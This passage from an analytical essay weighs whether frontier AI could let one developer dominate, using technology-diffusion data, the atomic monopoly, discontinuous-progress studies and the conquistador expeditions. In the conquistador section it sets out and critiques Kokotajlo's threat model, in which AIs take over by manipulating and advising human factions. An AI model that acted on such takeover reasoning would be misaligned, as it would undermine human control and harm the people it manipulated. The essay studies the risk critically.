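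Anthropic reported at the same time that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is compatible with the 26 per cent figure. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time for the 64 per cent or so at level 3, the work would go about 2.4 times as fast. The gain depends mostly on the tasks that people still direct and how long they take to check the results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

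Results on individual tasks look more dramatic. IFP describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time improved it by 23 per cent. But the problem had a score that a model could keep trying to raise. Much research has no such score, so the result may be weak evidence about the speed of a whole research programme. Anthropic's own tests suggest that capabilities began to improve faster with its Mythos models. As of August 2026, Epoch's independent data showed no recent acceleration, though Epoch's index could miss one that so far appears only in unreleased models.

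Kokotajlo's corrected argument implies that even a real acceleration would lengthen a lead only if rivals couldn't share in it. If a lead were growing, the public record should show leaders staying at the top for longer and others continuing to fall further behind on the same test. So far, leaders have stayed at the top only briefly, and Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag has grown by only about a month.

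This is evidence against the strong claim that the best model already gives its owner a compounding advantage, but it is much weaker evidence about the next few years. If a company had just started to pull ahead internally and released only what it needed to keep its customers, the public record would look nearly the same as if its rivals were level with it. To distinguish these two cases, an outsider would need to know when each company first used a model internally, how the model scored then and how much faster research went afterwards. Anthropic has said it will bring in independent evaluators to monitor such measures, but an evaluator at one company can establish only how fast that company is moving. Measuring its lead would require comparable dates from its rivals.

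## What the spread of earlier technologies shows

Researchers have been comparing frontier AI models for only a few years, but records of some earlier technologies cover two centuries. People who expect AI to spread widely compare it to electricity, while those who worry about a single dominant actor compare it to the atomic bomb or even to the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

Comparisons with earlier technologies often fail to separate how fast people began to use a technology from how many actors could produce it. More than half of the world's people own a smartphone, but very few countries have a company that could make the chip inside one.

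### How fast use has spread

The best-known estimates of how long countries take to start using a technology come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. It defines the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its adoption in a given country, which is different from the lag between two AI developers. The average lag was 47 years and the median 35. The version published in 2010 gives an average of 45 years (Comin and Hobijn, 2010).

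Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from the shape of each country's growth in use, which is steep at first and then flattens. If a country's steamship tonnage was still rising steeply when America's had levelled off, that country had presumably started later. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, which is 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788. The estimates are better for ranking countries than for dating their first ships, since Japanese companies were running steamers by the 1870s. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or too imprecise.

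They found that countries adopted newer technologies faster. If one technology was ten years younger than another, its average lag was 4.3 years shorter. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for both personal computers and mobile phones, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

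Part of this acceleration may come from the method. The first commercial 4G network opened in 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country in the sample could show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G. Not all recent technologies have spread fast, either. Fink and colleagues estimate lags of 37 years for electric cars, counting from a 1973 prototype, and 56 years for solar power, counting from the first silicon cell in 1954. The short lags are mostly for digital services that could reuse older networks and already had customers.

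Countries can also adopt a technology early and still use it much less than others do. Comin and Mestieri (2013) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that over two centuries the gap between rich and poor countries in when they adopted technologies narrowed, but the gap in how much they used them widened. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies, on average, use a technology about 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. The estimate for 4G is 135 per cent, but it is based on the number of people within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

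Electric motors took decades to spread through factories. According to David (1990), only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899, and motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power capacity in factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Devine (1983) puts it at about 78 per cent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned a long shaft under the ceiling, with belts running down to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity at first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved a little power. The big gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few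 owners wanted to scrap a sound building to do this. Productivity in American manufacturing rose sharply only after the First World War.

Those delays slowed the companies that made motors much less than the factories that used them. General Electric and Westinghouse could keep improving their motors while their customers waited for old buildings to wear out.

### How many could produce it

The table puts five technologies on both measures.

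| Technology | How use spread | Who can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Average country lag of 49 years; about nine in ten people now have it | Thousands of power companies, and anyone with a solar panel |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states in about 80 years | The same nine states |
| Personal computers | Average country lag of 14 years | Hundreds of firms assemble them, but two designed the processors in most of them |
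| Smartphones | More than half of the world's people within about 16 years of the first iPhone | Dozens of brands, but two operating systems run nearly all of them and two or three firms make the most advanced chips |
| The most advanced chip-making machines | About half a dozen chip makers have bought them | One company, ASML |

ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Its Japanese competitors Nikon and Canon led the market for chip-printing machines in the 1990s, but neither ever sold a machine of this kind. Billions of people use phones whose chips depend on ASML, and it has remained the only producer of these machines even as the number of phones has grown.

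The number of producers also depends on which part of the supply chain one counts. Anyone with a solar panel can generate electricity, but three companies make most of the world's largest gas turbines. Similarly, thousands of firms sell AI products, but only a few organisations train the models those products use.

ASML's monopoly hasn't let it dominate anyone, though. It buys its mirrors from the German company Zeiss and sells its best machines to a handful of customers, so it would soon be in trouble if it tried to dictate terms to all of them. The Dutch government decides where it may export, and under American pressure has kept these machines out of China since 2019. States therefore hold much of the power that comes with the monopoly. An AI company would escape these limits only if its own systems could replace its suppliers and customers, or overpower the government.

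Governments have long tried to stop other countries from learning their production methods. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, memorised the design of its machines and sailed for America in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had a mill running in Rhode Island, 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning frame in Britain.

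In Fink and colleagues' data, the average adoption lag for mechanical spindles across 25 countries is 117 years. Little can be inferred from this average about how soon the fastest of those countries caught up. The 21 years matter more to the risk of domination, because a leader loses its monopoly when one capable rival catches up.

### AI on the same two measures

About 18 per cent of American firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22 per cent in July 2026, according to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Economists often describe this kind of growth with an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the ratio of adopters to non-adopters rises by the same percentage every year. If electric motors went from 5 per cent of factory power in 1899 to 50 per cent in 1920, the ratio of electric to other power rose from 1:19 to 1:1, or by about 15 per cent a year. At that rate, the share would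 reach 78 per cent in 1929, which matches Devine's figure.

The ratio of American firms using AI to those not using it rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, a rate of about 46 per cent a year. If that rate continued, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2029. Two survey results are weak evidence for such a projection, however, and if the share of firms using AI instead kept rising by half a percentage point a month, as it did in those eight months, it would not reach half until early 2031.

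Firms therefore seem to be adopting AI faster than they adopted motors, but the two series measure different things. The share of power capacity shows how much factories relied on motors. A firm can count as an AI user when only a few of its staff draft letters with a chatbot, which is more like counting a factory as electrified once it has installed one motor. The share of work that firms do with AI is presumably well below 22 per cent.

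Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or about one person in seven, less than four years after its launch. They needed only a phone or computer and an internet connection, which most of them already had. They all use one company's models. They could switch to a competitor, or to open-weight models that trail by some months, but very few could build a replacement, so the production of frontier AI is more like that of smartphone chips than that of electricity.

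### Whether invention or use gave countries power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he uses the history of industrial revolutions and statistical analysis to study why some states adapted to new technologies at scale better than others. He argues that a country gains most from technologies that many industries can use, and that it needs many ordinary engineers to apply them.

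In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more by spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering across its industries. In the 1980s Japanese companies took about half of the world market for computer chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding attributes this partly to how widely American firms and universities had spread computing skills. He applied the argument to AI and concluded that the United States was better placed than China.

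Comin and Hobijn's results support part of this. They calculated that differences in when countries adopted technologies account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. But Ding explains how states rose over decades, and an invention can matter in war before it has spread through an economy. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates in the First World War, German chemists could make explosives from nitrogen in the air, using a process the country's chemical industry had only recently developed. Without it Germany might have run out of ammunition early in the war, though having the process first did not prevent its defeat.

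Ding's argument may also apply less well if AI can do an engineer's job. A country short of engineers could then buy or run AI systems to do the work, and the advantage of having trained many engineers would shrink.

A technology that spreads widely within only a few countries can also help those countries dominate others. In the First Opium War (1839–42), British steamships towed warships up Chinese rivers and helped defeat an empire with more than ten times Britain's population. By 1914 a few European states ruled nearly all of Africa and much of Asia. No single country dominated the world, because several rivals had steamships, railways and modern guns, but this did little to protect countries that had none.

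Long adoption lags can therefore support either side of the debate, because they give society time to adjust to a new technology but also give early users a long period in which others can't match them.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. The Soviet Union first tested one on 29 August 1949. The roughly four years between those tests are the clearest case in modern history of one country having a monopoly on a weapon that looked decisive.

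During those four years, the Soviet Union helped communist governments take power across eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. In 1946 it rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The American bombs did not prevent any of this, partly because there were so few, about nine in 1946 and fifty in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect such an attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning much of western Europe.

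The Americans also never tried to use the monopoly for conquest. It is hard to know how much their restraint mattered, and a more ruthless government might have built bombs faster and issued ultimatums. But the officers' estimate suggests that the weapons were inadequate even to back ultimatums. The United States needed longer to build a decisive arsenal than the Soviet Union needed to build a deterrent.

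American officials also misjudged their lead. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had passed on details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. A government that believes it is four years ahead in AI could be making the same mistake.

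After the American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended, many people expected the weapons to spread quickly. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. After the United States and the Soviet Union, Britain (1952), France (1960), China (1964), India (1974), Pakistan (1998) and North Korea (2006) tested weapons, and Israel is thought to have built some without announcing it. South Africa built six and later dismantled them.

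Secrecy about bomb design explains little of why so few states have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, a weapons laboratory in California asked three young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from published sources, and they produced a credible design in under three years. Enriching uranium and producing plutonium are far more difficult, and treaties, inspections and alliances have given most states reasons not to try.

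A stolen AI model is ready to run, whereas someone who stole a bomb design still needed years of industrial work to build the bomb. AI chips play some of the role of enriched uranium, but ordinary businesses buy these chips in large numbers and have never been able to buy weapons-grade uranium.

### Sudden jumps in technology

People who expect one actor to pull ahead can point to cases of abrupt progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 21 case studies and 38 trends, from the size of ships to the speed of travel. It measures each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each clearly contributed more than another century on the earlier trend would have.

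Nuclear weapons are the most famous example. According to early results reported in Discover magazine, they represented about 6,000 years of previous progress in explosive power for a given weight. But at first they were only about as deadly as a large fleet of ordinary bombers. American incendiary bombs killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945.

The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend one compares it with. Suppose a vehicle's speed has been rising by 0.1 knots a year and stands at 10 knots when a new design reaches 100. At the old pace, that increase would have taken 900 years. If speed had instead been growing by 2 per cent a year, it would have taken about 116 years. AI Impacts checked whether its largest results survived small changes to the trend, but readers should still treat the exact numbers with caution.

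A large jump also needn't give its maker a long lead. AI Impacts (2015) lists the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental missile, as a jump of about 500 years of progress, at the previous rate, in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. The R-7 made its first successful long-range flight in August 1957. The American Atlas made its first full-range flight only 15 months later, in November 1958, because American engineers had been working on the same idea. The size of a jump is measured against past progress, so it doesn't show how long the lead will last, which depends on what rivals are already building.

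The study doesn't show how often such jumps happen, since it mainly covers cases that seemed likely to contain one. It does show that technological change isn't always gradual, which weakens any AI forecast based only on a smooth trend.

### Three small expeditions

Kokotajlo looked further back for evidence that a small group can overpower much larger ones. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he describes three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes from opponents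 who had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo thinks Cortés was able to conquer Mexico because the invaders had more experience of this kind of war and diplomacy, as well as better weapons. That experience let them find allies, take hostages and judge when they could break a promise. He thinks 500 local warriors with the same equipment but without the Spaniards probably would not have succeeded. He infers that an AI might take over with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, perhaps by advising some humans in a fight against others. Because the invaders were also fighting among themselves, he thinks AIs might take over despite being rivals.

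In the comments, Matthew Barnett and others objected that European diseases were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. By some estimates, these diseases killed 90 to 95 per cent of the native population there. Africans had long been exposed to many of the same diseases, and Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

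The historical record partly supports him. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered the Aztec capital and taken the emperor hostage, and disease had little to do with Afonso's victories. But smallpox devastated the Aztec capital before the final siege, and in Peru an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor and so helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

Local allies were at least as important. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so roughly one per cent of his army was Spanish. One could fairly describe the war as a revolt by the Aztecs' enemies, who joined a small foreign force and then lost control of the result. Even so, it is a warning about AI, because people could make the same mistake by using a powerful AI against their rivals.

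The conquistadors had several failed expeditions, although Kokotajlo says they didn't have many and denies that he picked only successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 men through the south-east of North America from 1539 and conquered nothing. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to competing spice traders. The successful expeditions prove that a tiny force can sometimes win, but working out how often requires counting the failures too.

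The Aztecs and Incas were also unusually isolated. The Inca emperor apparently knew nothing of the conquest of Mexico eleven years earlier, whereas a government today would hear about an attack on another country within hours. None of the Aztecs' neighbours was close to making its own steel, guns and ships, but a leading AI developer may have rivals only a few months behind.

None of the three commanders kept power for long. The Spanish king appointed a viceroy over Mexico in 1535, other Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and the king of Portugal replaced Afonso before Afonso died in 1515. States took over what the small expeditions had won, much as Christiano expects a government to take over a dominant AI company. That precedent applies only if the state remains stronger than the conqueror, as Spain did.

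### Choosing the comparison

A reference class is the set of cases that someone uses to estimate a probability. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace makes its effect here easy to calculate. If something has happened in s out of n cases, the estimated chance that it will happen next time is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

None of the 15 technologies in Comin and Hobijn's study let one actor dominate the world, so the rule of succession gives 1/17, or about 6 per cent. All three expeditions Kokotajlo describes defeated much larger opponents, which gives 4/5, or 80 per cent. Combining the two sets gives 4/20, or 20 per cent. The estimate therefore varies more than tenfold with the choice of cases. None of these numbers is suitable as a forecast, because the cases aren't a random sample and dominating the world is a much larger achievement than conquering Mexico.

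The same problem affects the normal-technology thesis, which predicts that AI's effects will be slow because those of earlier inventions were. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. That is a fair logical point, since two things can both spread gradually and have little else in common. Another critic, in the EA Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, but it isn't clear what work they would move to if machines replaced brains too.

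The difference between AI and earlier technologies that matters most for the number of actors is that no earlier technology did its own research. Machinists use machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades, but people still had to think of the improvements, which limited the speed of progress. If AI systems took over that work, the history of earlier technologies would offer no direct evidence about how fast a leader could move.

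Production has most often spread through people who knew how to do the work, and automated research might close that route. Slater brought the design of a cotton mill across the Atlantic from memory, and Fuchs could give away the design of the bomb because he had helped to build it. A company whose AI systems make most of the discoveries would employ fewer people who understood those discoveries well enough to pass them on. But a thief could copy the systems' parameters onto a few disks, though no spy could have carried away a working cotton mill or plutonium factory. Anyone with the copy and the chips to run it would have a system that could continue the research.
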